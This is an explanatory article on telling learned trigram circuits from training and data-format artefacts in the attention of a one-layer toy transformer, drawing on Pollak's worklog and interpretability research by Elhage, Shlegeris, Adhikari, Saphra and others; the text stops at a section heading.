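# Telling learned trigram circuits from training artefacts in the attention of toy transformers

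## A trigram model and an unexplained attention pattern

A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence of symbols and, in its most common form, predicts the next one. Its characteristic component is attention. At each position, the network computes a set of weights, summing to one, that determine how much it reads from that position and each earlier one. The table of these weights is called the attention pattern. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what a network computes from its parameters and internal activity, and researchers in the field often look at attention patterns first because they are easy to plot. Training can also leave marks on the parameters that are not part of a solution to the task, and some of these produce attention patterns that look like the whole solution.

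Tom Pollak ran into this problem in *Interpreting a Trigram Model*, his worklog on a transformer with one layer and a single attention head. The model reads sequences of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 75. Random tokens make up 95% of the training data, and the other 5% comes from trigrams, which are three adjacent tokens (X, Y, Z) in which X followed by Y predicts Z. No model can predict the random tokens better than chance, so nearly everything there is to learn is a fixed list of trigrams.

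Models like this one are made as exercises. Someone trains a small network on an artificial task and publishes the weights, and the solver has to find the algorithm. Callum McDougall's *Monthly Algorithmic Problems in Mech Interp* (2023) was a series of these exercises for the ARENA training course, and Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* continue the format in 2026. Pollak was working on a November challenge of this kind.

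He first tested whether the model needed its MLP, the multilayer perceptron that follows attention in a standard transformer layer and transforms the vector at each position separately. He trained a second model without one, and the two performed similarly.

| | Attention only | Attention and MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Trigrams correct | 251 (90.6%) | 267 (96.4%) |
| Average probability on the correct token | 0.71 | 0.80 |
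| Training loss | 4.176 | 4.157 |

Pollak saw no meaningful difference between the two models, considering that the MLP adds parameters, and concluded that the trigram circuit does not require an MLP. The percentages imply 277 trigrams in total, so the attention-only model missed 26 and the full model 10. Pollak gives one set of figures for each model, and a gap of that size might shrink or grow with another random seed (the number that fixes a run's initialisation and data order). Attention alone can evidently learn most of the trigrams. Pollak only guessed at what the MLP does when it is present, suggesting that it may help the head to hold more trigrams.

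Pollak next looked at where the head attends. In one plotted example, position 18, which held the Y of a trigram, attended to the token before it. To see whether this was general, he marked every position in a batch of sequences where the previous-token attention (the weight a position gives to the token immediately before it) exceeded 0.2. He also marked every position where the model gave the actual next token a probability above 0.2, which he counted as a correct prediction in this check. After he allowed for the one-step offset between Y and Z, the two sets were identical. He wondered whether the relation was "perfectly causal".

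Pollak had excluded the first and last positions from the comparison. The first token has no predecessor. The last position often attended strongly to the token before it, although no Z can follow it in the sequence. It may have been responding to a prefix pair, the first two tokens (X, Y) of a learned trigram, that happened to fall at the end of the sequence. The training process may also have caused the pattern, for instance if the positional vector for that slot was never properly trained. Pollak could not tell which. He found it strange that the position attended to its neighbour instead of defaulting to its own token, but said he was getting sidetracked and returned to the trigrams.

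The log is personal and unfinished, and its observations are not established findings. Pollak says the last position behaves this way "some of the time" and "quite often", but he gives no count, and he is still guessing at how the head recognises a pair when the log ends. The log is still useful as a clean example because the model is tiny and the right answer is a known list.

### From tokens to a prediction

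Tokens are the units that a transformer reads. In a language model they are words or pieces of words, and here they are 75 arbitrary symbols. The model holds a learned vector for each symbol, the token embedding, and another learned vector for each of the 50 positions, the positional embedding. As Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, set out the standard arithmetic, the input at position $t$ is simply the sum of the two:

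$$x_t = \text{embedding of the token at } t + \text{embedding of position } t.$$

In Pollak's model each of these vectors has 32 entries. The positional embeddings start out random and change only through training, so nothing in the architecture marks position 17 as the neighbour of position 18. The model has to learn relative distance separately for each position, whereas some other designs build it in.

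From each input the attention head computes three more vectors by multiplying with learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query at position $t$ with the key at position $s$ gives a score for how strongly $t$ should read from $s$. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights. Leaving aside a constant scaling factor,

$$A_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(\text{query}_t \cdot \text{key}_s)}{\sum_{s' \le t} \exp(\text{query}_t \cdot \text{key}_{s'})}.$$

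The sum stops at $t$ because the causal mask sets the weight on every later position to zero. Without the mask, the model could copy the next token from the sequence instead of predicting it.

Softmax weights depend on the differences between scores. If 49 of the 50 scores available to the last position are equal, the remaining one must be about 2.5 higher to get a weight of 0.2, and about 6 higher to get 0.9. If all 50 are equal, each gets 0.02. Early positions have fewer tokens to attend to, so a head that spread its attention evenly would put more than 0.2 on the previous token at the second, third and fourth tokens of every sequence. Pollak's match is therefore a little more informative than it first appears, because it leaves no room for false alarms at those positions, and the head must have been putting its weight elsewhere there. Pollak was surprised that the last position did not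 default to its own token, which suggests that ordinary positions mostly attend to themselves.

Once the attention weights are fixed, the head adds up the value vectors in those proportions, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the vector already at position $t$. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed that a head's computation separates into a QK circuit, the combined query and key matrices that decide where it attends, and an OV circuit, the combined value and output matrices that decide what it writes once it attends. An attention pattern shows only what the QK circuit does. Elhage and colleagues mostly studied transformers without MLPs and reported much less success in understanding MLP layers. Pollak's attention-only variant also omits the MLP, which is not a negligible part of his full model, with about 1,300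 weights compared with about 2,000 in the attention head.

The last matrix, the unembedding, turns the vector at each position into 75 numbers, one per token, and a second softmax converts these into probabilities for the next token. Training adjusts all the matrices to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over the scored positions. A probability of 0.80 gives a loss of 0.22, and uniform guessing over 75 tokens gives a loss of $\ln 75$, or 4.317.

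Both of Pollak's losses are close to that last number, as expected when 95% of the data is noise. He also reports each loss as a fraction, 0.344 without the MLP and 0.258 with it, but doesn't define the fraction. Both values fit, to within rounding, a scale where 1 is the loss of a model that guesses uniformly everywhere and 0 is the loss of one that guesses uniformly at 95% of positions and predicts the other 5% correctly with certainty. If he used that scale, the attention-only model went about 66% of the way from 1 to 0, and the full model about 74%. The "5%" would also be the share of tokens that are predictable, one Z per planted trigram.

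The choice of positions to average over matters for the puzzle at the end of the sequence. Next-token targets are the same sequence shifted by one, so 50 tokens yield only 49 comparisons. In TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability work, the documentation of the *transformer_lens.utilities.lm_utils module* therefore gives per-token accuracy a length one less than that of the sequence. Some experiments leave out far more positions. In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations When Trained on Human Working Memory* (2024), a small transformer reads a stream of instructions and symbols and receives loss only where it must output "same" or "different". Whether the last position of Pollak's model went unscored depends on how the training code cut its sequences.

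### Memorised trigrams, skip-trigrams and in-context n-grams

Several lines of research use the word "trigram" or something near it, and results do not carry over freely from one to another.

Pollak's trigrams are the same for every sequence, and the model has to memorise them in its weights. The most similar task in the theoretical literature is a simplified version of factual recall from *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024). Each sequence contains a subject token and a relation token at random positions among noise tokens, and ends with a special marker. The model must then output the answer for that subject and relation, such as the capital of a particular country. Nichani, Lee and Bietti proved that a one-layer transformer with only attention can answer every such question correctly if its embeddings are wide enough and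 its number of attention parameters grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts. If the transformer also has an MLP, the MLP's parameters can store the facts instead.

This agrees with what Pollak found when he removed the MLP, but it also weakens his inference about the full model. If either attention or the MLP can hold the list, a good score without the MLP shows that attention is enough, but not how the two divide the storage when both are present. The theorem concerns what suitable weights could do, with random embeddings and up to logarithmic factors, so it does not predict how many trigrams a 16-dimensional head will learn. The task is also different, because the two key tokens need not be adjacent and the model answers only at the end.

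A skip-trigram is a rule of the form "A ... B, then C", where A can be any distance before B. Elhage and colleagues used the term to describe what one-layer attention-only models do: the head at the current token B attends to an earlier A and raises the probability of C. One of their examples is "keep ... in" followed by "mind". In English text a word like "keep" is still informative from several words away, but in Pollak's data it would not be. By the last position of a 50-token sequence, a given token X has about a 48% chance of having already appeared by accident, so a rule that ignored distance would apply wrongly to nearly half the Ys there. The model has to detect whether X comes immediately before Y, which requires the positional embeddings as well as the token embeddings.

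Some attention heads specialise in position. Elhage and colleagues describe a one-layer language model with a head that attends to either the current token or the previous one. In the two-layer models of Bietti and colleagues, the first-layer head always attends to the previous token, whatever the tokens are. At a single position, the attention pattern of such a head is indistinguishable from that of a head that has detected a trigram.

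An in-context n-gram task has no fixed list. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) drew a new Markov chain, a table of probabilities for which token follows which, for each training example. Memorising any one table is then useless, and the model must estimate the current one from the sequence. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (2024) gives a simple counting rule for doing this in the two-token case. If the current token is A, the estimated probability that B comes next is the number of earlier places where B followed A, divided by the number of earlier places where any token followed A. Transformers carry out this rule with an induction head, which finds earlier occurrences of the current token and reads the tokens that came after them.

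An induction head normally needs two layers, because a first head must label each token with its predecessor before a second can search by that label. Bietti and colleagues compared one-layer and two-layer models on a task that mixes memorised pairs with pairs specific to each sequence. When the special tokens were the same throughout training, the two-layer model predicted the sequence-specific continuations after their first occurrence with over 99% accuracy, compared with around 55% for the one-layer model. Pollak's model has only one layer, too few for an induction head, but its task doesn't require one because the list never changes. Most published work on how previous-token attention develops during training concerns in-context tasks, so it applies to a memorised list only by analogy.

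### What an ideal predictor would do

Even a perfect model would generally give Z a probability below 1 after X and Y, which matters when interpreting a probability of 0.71 or 0.80. X and Y determine Z in the trigram, but the random filler sometimes also produces X and Y side by side, and Z need not follow them there.

Take one trigram and one position. Let $q$ be the probability that the data generator has planted this trigram with its Y at this position. Let $c$ be the probability that the same two tokens turn up there by accident. The filler draws each token independently from $V$ possibilities, so $c$ is about $1/V^2$. The prefix pair therefore appears with total probability $q + c$. After a planted pair, Z follows with certainty. After an accidental one it follows only as often as any other token, with probability $1/V$. The probability of seeing all three tokens is thus $q + c/V$, and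 dividing gives

$$P(Z \mid X, Y) \approx \frac{q + c/V}{q + c}.$$

This ignores rare overlaps, such as a pair made of one planted token and one random token. The average cross-entropy loss is lowest when a model outputs these conditional probabilities, so training pushes towards this value and no further. A model that gave Z a higher probability would lower its loss slightly on the planted trigrams but raise it more on the accidental ones.

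With $V = 75$, $c$ is 1/5,625, or about 0.00018. Setting $q = 4c$ gives $(4 + 1/75)/5$, or about 0.80. This value of $q$ is illustrative, so the match with the full model's average of 0.80 is not evidence about that model. If the generator planted each trigram equally often, and their Zs together made up 5% of the tokens, $q = 4c$ would correspond to about 70 trigrams. With 35 trigrams the ideal rises to 0.89, and with 140 it falls to 0.67. Pollak does not give the number of trigrams.

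The same arithmetic shows why the model should use attention. Suppose Y is the middle of only one trigram. At the illustrative rate, a predictor given Y but not the token before it would assign Z a probability of about 0.06, compared with 0.013 for a blind guess. A model can learn to do this without attending to other positions. Attending to X, the token before Y, raises the probability to 0.80.

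Accidental prefix pairs are a problem for the 0.2 match. The model can't distinguish them from planted pairs when it predicts the next token, so a head that has learned the trigram should attend to X in both cases. But 74 times out of 75, the token after an accidental pair is not Z. Those positions would be in Pollak's set of high-attention positions but not in his set of correct predictions, so the two sets would differ. At $q = 4c$ there would be one accidental pair for every four planted ones, far too many for the sets to match exactly on a batch of any size.

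So the sequences he checked probably contained few or no accidental pairs. The batch may have been small, or the list may have been short, with each trigram planted much more often than the illustration assumes. Or the generator may have filtered out accidental pairs, in which case $c$ is zero, the ideal probability is 1, and an average of 0.80 falls short. The log does not contain enough information to decide between these possibilities. Which one is true also matters for the last position, because one of Pollak's two explanations for the attention there requires accidental pairs.

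### Task circuit or artefact

A task circuit is the part of the trained weights that lowers the loss by using the structure built into the task. In Pollak's model, it would be the weights that make a Y attend to its X and then raise the probability of Z. Weights that produce an attention pattern without improving any prediction are not a task circuit, even if the pattern resembles one that a task circuit would produce.

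An optimisation artefact is a pattern that the task does not require, left by initialisation, the optimiser or an unfinished stage of training. Random starting weights can introduce a bias that training never removes. Training can also stop before the model reaches a solution. In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025), for example, two heads attend to the previous token for a time before one of them shifts to the token two places back. Someone who plotted the attention during that plateau would see two clear previous-token heads and might mistake them for the finished mechanism.

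Data-format artefacts come from how the experimenter builds, cuts or scores the sequences. Possible causes include fixed sequence length, special tokens at the start or end, and positions without a target. These regularities in the training set-up would remain even if the trigrams were removed.

Suppose the last position in Pollak's model gives a weight of 0.9 to the token before it. The attention pattern alone doesn't show why, because each score going into the softmax already combines contributions from the tokens and the positions. A learned prefix pair at the end of the sequence would produce this weight, with the head doing the same thing there as at position 18. A positional vector for the last slot would also produce it if, because of its random starting value, the vector happened to match the key of the slot before. The format could have the same effect if it kept the last slot out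 of the loss, because nothing would then correct how the head behaved there after being trained on other positions.

The explanations can also be true together. The head's query and key matrices are shared across all 50 positions, and training shaped them to make Ys attend to earlier Xs. When applied to a positional vector that training never adjusted, those matrices might produce strong attention to the previous token even with no trigram present. The matrices would then be part of the task circuit, the positional vector would be left over from initialisation, and the data format would explain why training never corrected the pattern.

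## The case for reading attention as the learned circuit

Attention patterns come from weights, and in a small enough model the weights are readable. Elhage and colleagues based their case for interpreting attention on this. They showed that in a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP, the weight matrices multiply out into tables whose rows and columns are tokens. Anyone who sees a Y attend to its X can look in these tables for the reason, and can also look up how attending to that X affects the prediction.

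### Multiplying out the weights

Each head has two of these tables. The QK table gives the score for each pair of tokens when a position holding the first reads from a position holding the second. The OV table gives how much reading each token raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token, which is the number the model assigns to that token before the final softmax. A third table, the product of the embedding and the unembedding, belongs to no head and gives the current token's direct effect on the prediction, without any attention.

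Elhage and colleagues justify treating the QK and OV tables separately with a thought experiment. They imagine running the model once to record the attention weights, then again with those weights held fixed. The logits are then a linear function of the tokens, so the contributions of all the tokens add up, and an analyst can list them one by one. Layer normalisation, a rescaling step in most transformers, complicates this slightly, and they set it aside.

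Critics had argued that attention weights are a poor guide to which tokens matter to a model's output. Elhage and colleagues replied that the answer depends on how the heads interact. In a deeper model, one head can read what an earlier head has written, so a position may carry information about tokens other than its own. A one-layer model has no earlier head to read from, and they called the patterns of heads acting in isolation "straightforwardly interpretable".

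The tables can also show that training has changed the weights. Elhage and colleagues looked for heads that copy, meaning that attending to a token raises that token's logit. A copying table has mostly positive eigenvalues (the factors by which a matrix scales the combinations of tokens that it maps to multiples of themselves). Random matrices have equal numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues, and the OV tables had roughly equal numbers at initialisation. After training, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer language model appeared to be copying. Elhage and colleagues warned that positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying but do not prove it.

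"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" concluded that a one-layer attention-only transformer has no "algorithmic mystery" left, just as a giant linear regression has none. The model was still too large to read in full, because a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives each OV table 2.5 billion entries. Pollak's model has a vocabulary of 75 tokens, so each table has 5,625 entries and fits on a screen.

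### The attention score as four terms

Elhage and colleagues mostly left position out of their equations, but a trigram head can't work without it. Write $e_t$ for the embedding of the token at position $t$, $p_t$ for the embedding of the position itself, and $M$ for the combined query and key matrices. With $e_t + p_t$ as the input at each position, the score with which $t$ reads from $s$ expands into four terms:

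$$\text{score}(t,s) = e_t^\top M e_s + e_t^\top M p_s + p_t^\top M e_s + p_t^\top M p_s.$$

| Term | Entries in Pollak's model | What a large entry would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Token–token | 75 × 75 | Y reads from X wherever the two are |
| Token–position | 75 × 50 | Y reads from slot 12 whatever is in it |
| Position–token | 50 × 75 | Slot 50 reads from X whatever token slot 50 holds |
| Position–position | 50 × 50 | Slot 50 reads from slot 49 whatever the tokens are |

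A trigram head needs the token–token term to recognise the pair and the position–position term to check that the two tokens are adjacent. The other two terms have no obvious use in the task. Elhage and colleagues warn that QK entries are not comparable across reading tokens.

Absolute positions can encode "the one before" if the position vectors have the right geometry. Elhage and colleagues describe the case in which the vectors are sinusoidal. Moving one place along the sequence then rotates each sine-cosine pair in the vector by its own fixed angle, so a single matrix that undoes these rotations can match positions with their predecessors across all 50 slots.

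### A trigram head built by hand

A head with simple scores shows how the terms work together. Suppose the last position of a 50-token sequence holds the Y of a learned trigram. Any earlier token gets 5 points if it is X, and the previous position gets 5 points whatever it holds. The last position's score for attending to itself is 7.5. The other 48 keys get 0 unless they are X.

If the previous token is X, its total is 10, and its weight is

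$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10} + e^{7.5} + 48} \approx 0.92.$$

If it is some other token, and X appears nowhere else, its weight is

$$\frac{e^{5}}{e^{5} + e^{7.5} + 48} \approx 0.07.$$

| Token before Y | Weight on previous token | Weight on Y itself | Weight on the other 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Not X, and no X elsewhere | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Not X, but one X further back | 0.07 | 0.84 | 0.09 |

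One clue alone scores 5, below the threshold of 7.5, and the two together score 10, above it, so the head in effect computes "X, and immediately before". An X in the wrong place gets an attention weight of only 0.07. A cut-off of 0.2, like the one Pollak used, would separate this case from a correctly placed X.

The threshold also gives the head a default target, the current token. Softmax weights must sum to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when the previous token is not X. If self-attention scored 0 instead of 7.5, a previous token that was not X would get a weight of 0.75, because its 5 points would be the highest score available. Smaller scores would help only late in the sequence, where many irrelevant keys absorb the weight. With 2.5 points for each clue and 0 for everything else, a wrong predecessor gets 0.20 at the last position and a right one gets 0.75. At the fifth position,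 which has only four other keys, a wrong predecessor gets 0.75. With the original scores, including 7.5 for self-attention, the weights barely change along the sequence.

Elhage and colleagues also saw heads attend to certain tokens by default. They noted that the value vectors at those tokens tend to be small, so a head writes little when it attends to them. They therefore plotted attention weights multiplied by the length of the value vector, which shows how much the head moves from each position.

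Pollak's last position sometimes attended strongly to its neighbour, and the hand-built head suggests which weights to check. With no X before it, the previous token would reach a weight of one half if the position–position entry for slots 50 and 49 were about 2.5 points higher than usual, or if the self-score of slot 50 were about 2.9 points lower. In the second case, the head would be failing to rest. A learned prefix pair at the end of the sequence requires neither change, so the relevant entries for slot 50 could look like those of any other slot.

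A trained head would be messier. Pollak's head has 16 dimensions, so the four tables together can have a rank of at most 16. An exact table for 70 trigrams with no tokens in common would need a rank of 70 for the token–token part alone, so the head can only approximate it. Some error is tolerable, because a token match worth 2.5 points instead of 5 would still put about half the weight on X. But stray matches between unrelated tokens are likely, and some could occur at the end of a sequence.

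### False trigrams

The OV table records how reading X affects the prediction, regardless of which token reads it. Elhage and colleagues describe this as a factored form, in which one factor links the token read with the token reading it and the other links the token read with the output. If a single head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". They called these errors bugs and found them often, although they thought the gain from the correct trigrams probably outweighed the errors for the model overall.

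A trigram model has the same problem whenever two trigrams share their first token. Suppose the list contains (A, B, C) and (A, D, E). Attending to A adds 6 to the logits of both C and E, and the current token B directly adds 2 to the logit of C. After A and B, C has a logit of 8, E has 6 and the other 73 tokens have 0. The model gives C a probability of 0.86, but it also gives 0.12 to E, which would complete a trigram (A, B, E) that isn't on the list. A larger direct contribution from B to C would lower E's probability. But if that contribution is the same with and without A, it also makes the model predict C when A is absent. Even with a contribution of 2, B alone gives C a probability of 0.09.

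This kind of error is good evidence for reading the tables. An analyst can predict from the weights that the model will give E too high a probability after A and B, then run the model to check. The analyst could not predict this error from the attention pattern alone.

### Softmax competition

In 2023 Buck Shlegeris challenged the claim that a one-layer attention-only transformer is a collection of skip-trigrams that an analyst can read off the weights. His counterexample is a language of four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The model is given the first three characters and must predict the fourth, which is T if the first two are AC or BD and F if they are AD or BC.

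Skip-trigrams can't solve this. Each earlier character would add a fixed amount, $a$, $b$, $c$ or $d$, to the logit of T minus the logit of F. (Q is always present, so it adds only a constant, which we can absorb into $a$ and $b$.) The strings ending in T require $a + c > 0$ and $b + d > 0$, so $a + b + c + d > 0$. The strings ending in F require $a + d < 0$ and $b + c < 0$, so the same sum must be negative.

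Two attention heads can together solve the task for every string. When the current token is Q, one head gives B a very high score, C and D a score of 0, and A and Q very negative scores. If B is present, the head attends to B and writes nothing. If A is present instead, the head attends to whichever of C and D is present, writing T for C and F for D. The other head reverses the roles of A and B, and writes F for C and T for D.

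The trick works because tokens compete for attention. In the head that avoids A, attending to C makes T more likely, so the head's tables appear to contain the skip-trigram "C … Q, then T", but this rule applies only when B is absent. Shlegeris concluded that nobody can say what a single attention score does without knowing the other scores and which tokens occur together. For example, a language model might have a head that suggests related nouns in news articles but, in computer code, attends to a Python keyword and writes nothing. Someone reading the head's noun entries would not see that it is inactive in code.

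Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, welcomed the example and said he had not realised that competition could produce this behaviour. He still thought skip-trigrams were the right units. He compared a QK entry to the affinity of one protein for another. A protein with a higher affinity can block a weaker one from binding, but the weaker one still has an affinity. The 2021 paper had noted that the softmax compares all the available tokens.

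Olah and Shlegeris disagreed more deeply about how far an explanation should depend on the data. Shlegeris doubted that anyone would understand models without reference to their inputs. In an analogy with proteins, Olah distinguished a table of affinities, which also predicts what happens in unfamiliar mixtures, from a table of which proteins block which in practice. He worried that explanations like the second table would fail on new inputs. His own account of how language models do arithmetic, based only on arithmetic expressions, had failed when he returned to the full range of text. But he conceded that something counts as a "bug" only relative to a data distribution. "Keep … in bay" and "keep … in mind" are both part of the mechanism, and only a comparison with English makes the first an error.

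For the trigram model, most of this dispute is easy to settle because the experimenter wrote the data generator. The hand-built head illustrates Shlegeris's point on a small scale. Its entry of 5 for Y and X produces a weight of 0.92 or 0.07 depending on where X is, and the weight would be close to zero if another key scored 15. Applying the full set of tables to sequences from the known generator still gives the answer, but a single large entry is not enough, even if it matches a trigram on the list.

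### Two heads that cancel

Anthropic's own researchers misread a skip-trigram model soon afterwards. *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) described small one-layer transformers trained on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams appeared more often than chance. The researchers chose rules that all began with the same token, such as "0 … 1, then 4" and "0 … 2, then 5". One head can't implement both rules by attending to the 0, because its OV table would give the same output whether the current token was 1 or 2. The researchers called such rules OV-incoherent.

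When there were more rules than heads, every rule was spread over at least two heads. The researchers interpreted this as attention head superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has components by overlapping them, which causes some interference. They advised caution when studying any single head on its own.

Two months later Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) gave a different account, based on a simpler model with two heads. Head 0 always attends to the current token and predicts as if the 0 had already appeared, so a 1 raises 4 and a 2 raises 5. Head 1 attends to the 0 if it is present and writes nothing. Otherwise, it attends to the current token and writes the exact negative of head 0's output, so the two heads cancel and the model predicts a uniform distribution. This works for a large number of rules with no loss, so interference is not inevitable.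 The researchers wrote that they "no longer feel certain" that superposition was the best description. They added that the heads in trained models do not separate so neatly, and each takes a share of the rules.

Lawrence Chan, a researcher who commented on the episode, thought the researchers had missed the algorithm in their first account. A computation spread across several heads may look like superposition to someone who doesn't yet know what the model is computing. He suspected that the researchers went wrong by still thinking of a one-layer model as a set of skip-trigrams.

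Pollak's model could carry out a version of the cancelling arrangement with a single head, because the direct path from Y to the output can take the place of head 0. Suppose this path adds 8 to the logit of Z whenever the current token is Y. When the hand-built head attends to Y, its OV table can subtract the same 8. When X comes before Y, the head moves most of its weight to X, which need not add anything to the logit of Z. The subtraction almost disappears, leaving Z with a logit of about 7.3 and a probability of about 0.95.

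The cancelling head's attention pattern would be identical to that of a head that reads X to predict Z, but the OV table would distinguish them. The entry for X and Z is large and positive if the head carries information from X, while the entry for Y and Z is large and negative if the head works by cancelling. Weighting the pattern by value vectors would also help, because the resting position has a large value vector here, unlike the defaults that Elhage and colleagues described. The cancelling head would also avoid the false trigram (A, B, E), since B's net contribution would depend on whether A came before it. However, if Y is the middle of several trigrams, X must still help choose between their endings.

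Lauren Greenspan and Keith Wynroe followed up the Anthropic model with one in which the current token is always the same and the answer depends on two earlier tokens. Each sequence contains two signal tokens from the set 1 to 4 among some noise, and ends with a 0. The model must name the pair, ignoring order. One of the model's two heads learned to attend to 2 if it was present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1. The other learned the reverse order of preference.

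With 3 and 4 in the sequence, the head that prefers 2 attends to the 3. This implies that no 2 is present, so the head raises only the pairs (1, 3), (3, 3) and (3, 4). The other head attends to the 4, which rules out a 1, and raises (2, 4), (3, 4) and (4, 4). (3, 4) is the only pair that both heads raise. Each head therefore uses information about tokens it doesn't attend to. Chan pointed out that one head with at least four dimensions could do the task more simply, by attending equally to all the signal tokens and letting each one raise every pair it belongs to. One of the two authors agreed, but said that two-head models large enough for the simpler method still tended to learn the ordering, which is harder to read from the attention.

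### Larger models and a smaller circuit

Anthropic's researchers returned to the hypothesis of superposition across heads once they had better tools for studying real language models. In *Progress on Attention*, a preliminary report from 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained an interpretable substitute for the attention in one layer of an 18-layer transformer. The substitute had 100,000 features, each of which could combine the attention patterns of several heads. When the researchers restricted every feature to a single head, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. The restricted features also linked seemingly unrelated tokens more often. The researchers took these results as moderate evidence of superposition across heads. A separate experiment on two layers suggested that some features are also spread across layers.

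They had much less success explaining why heads attend where they do. They tried to rebuild attention patterns from simple pairs of query and key features, but could not match the originals closely with a reasonable number of active features. The 2021 tables therefore have no equivalent yet for attention in large models, where the QK circuit reads from whatever earlier layers have written. Pollak's attention-only model avoids both difficulties because it has one head and no earlier layer.

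Recent work on small models also supports the idea that training produces compact, readable circuits. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models to pick out the name that is not repeated. In English, the task is to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Adhikari reduced this to a start marker, two different names, a repeat of one of them, and a final marker, where the model must answer. The task uses six names, and the model's vectors have eight dimensions.

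A one-layer model with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about one half. With two heads and the same number of parameters, the model answered every sequence correctly. One head attends to the first two names and raises the scores of both. The other attends to the repeated name and to the name that occurs only once, and raises the score of the correct answer relative to the wrong one. When the model adds the heads' outputs, their contributions to the wrong name roughly cancel. Adhikari admits that the division is imperfect, because the second head's output also partly raises both names.

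The result supports the case for readable circuits, within limits. Only 60 sequences exist, and every training batch contained all of them, so perfect accuracy doesn't show that the model learned a general rule for repeated names. The evidence for the circuit comes from analysis of the weights and from interventions. Adhikari presents the work as building on Shlegeris's argument, since bigrams and skip-trigrams can't solve the task. The circuit is easy to describe but isn't a list of skip-trigrams.

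The paper also covers a model with two layers and one head in each, and its account of that model has changed. According to an earlier abstract, the second layer uses the first mainly through query and value interactions. This became query and key interactions in the revised preprint's abstract and in the version that Adhikari (2026) published under the same title at an ACL student workshop. Adhikari tested these connections by subtracting the first layer's output from the input to the second layer's query, key or value matrix. Accuracy fell by about 100% for the query, 93.33% for the value and 26.67% for the key. On a set of 60 sequences, the last two figures correspond to 56 and 16 sequences. In the body of the revised preprint, Adhikari still concludes that the model relies on queries and values, and gives no reason for the new wording. The older wording fits the experiment better. "Query-key"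 may be a loose name for anything that changes where the head attends, but that would leave out the large effect of the value connection.

The one-layer model also shows a pattern similar to Pollak's puzzle. Adhikari replaced all six name embeddings with their average, which made the names indistinguishable to the model. The contrasting head, reading from the final marker, still attended mostly to the position just before it. In the four-part score, much of that attention comes from position rather than token identity, but it is still part of how the model solves the task because that position always holds the repeated name. In Adhikari's set-up, only the final marker counts towards the loss, so training would be expected to shape its attention, whereas the last position in Pollak's model may have had no loss at all.

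## The case for reading attention as a product of training history

Elhage and colleagues, and later Adhikari, explained attention patterns by working out what a model's final weights do. Training produces those weights through thousands of small updates from a random start, and some of what the weights contain may depend more on the sequence of updates than on the task. Naomi Saphra argued in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) that researchers who study only the trained model have trouble telling a useful analysis from a pleasing story.

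The title compares such researchers to people who explained animals' traits before the theory of evolution. A feature of a network may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, because it has lost a function it had earlier in training. It may also be a side effect that never had a function, which is how Saphra describes junk DNA. Either explanation could apply to the last position in Pollak's model.

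Two models with identical weights compute the same thing from the same input, whatever their training histories, so the claim that nobody can explain a pattern from the finished weights is too strong if taken literally. Studying the history can explain why training produced these weights and not others, and show whether more training would change them. Saphra's own position is closer to this. She accepts that static analysis can support simple claims, for example that a neuron is active when some property is present, and that causal claims need interventions. She proposes repeating any analysis on several checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

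Her example is a study in which she and her co-authors trained text classifiers from different random seeds and found that the models fell into clusters that generalised differently. One cluster might have been an earlier stage of the other, which would mean only that some runs were slower. Checkpoints showed that the models most central to each cluster settled more firmly into it as training continued, although some other models moved to the better cluster.

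### The circuit for an in-context trigram task

The most detailed evidence for this view comes from in-context trigram tasks, where theory gives both the finished circuit and the simpler solutions on the way to it. In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, Varre, Yüce and Flammarion work with a family of counting rules called k-gram estimators, which includes the two-token rule described earlier. A k-gram estimator takes the last $k-1$ tokens, finds every earlier place where the same tokens appeared in the same order, and predicts in proportion to what came next. For $k = 3$,

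$$\hat{p}_3(z \mid x, y) = \frac{\text{number of times } x, y, z \text{ appeared in a row}}{\text{number of times } x, y \text{ appeared with any token after them}}.$$

Suppose the sequence so far is A B C D B E A B. The three estimators then disagree about the next token.

| Estimator | Tokens it matches | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram ($k=1$) | None | B 3/8, A 2/8, and 1/8 each for C, D and E |
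| Bigram ($k=2$) | B | C 1/2, E 1/2 |
| Trigram ($k=3$) | A then B | C with certainty |

Varre and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer that computes the trigram rule. The first layer has two heads that attend by position alone, one to the previous token and the other to the token two places back. The model stores the results side by side, so each position then holds its own token and the two before it.

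The second layer has a single head. At the final B, this head raises an earlier position's attention score by a fixed amount if the token just before that position was B, and by the same amount again if the token two places before it was A. If each match adds 5, the C in the example scores 10 and the E scores 5, so C gets a weight of 0.99 after the softmax. The head copies the tokens it attends to, so this weight is also the predicted probability of C.

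In this circuit, the previous-token head supplies both the first token of each earlier position's history and the A before the final B. The head that reads two places back is useful only in combination with the previous-token head.

With Pollak's fixed list, the finished solution requires only previous-token attention. In the in-context task, the same attention is enough for the bigram rule but is only part of the trigram circuit.

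### Why training can stall at a bigram solution

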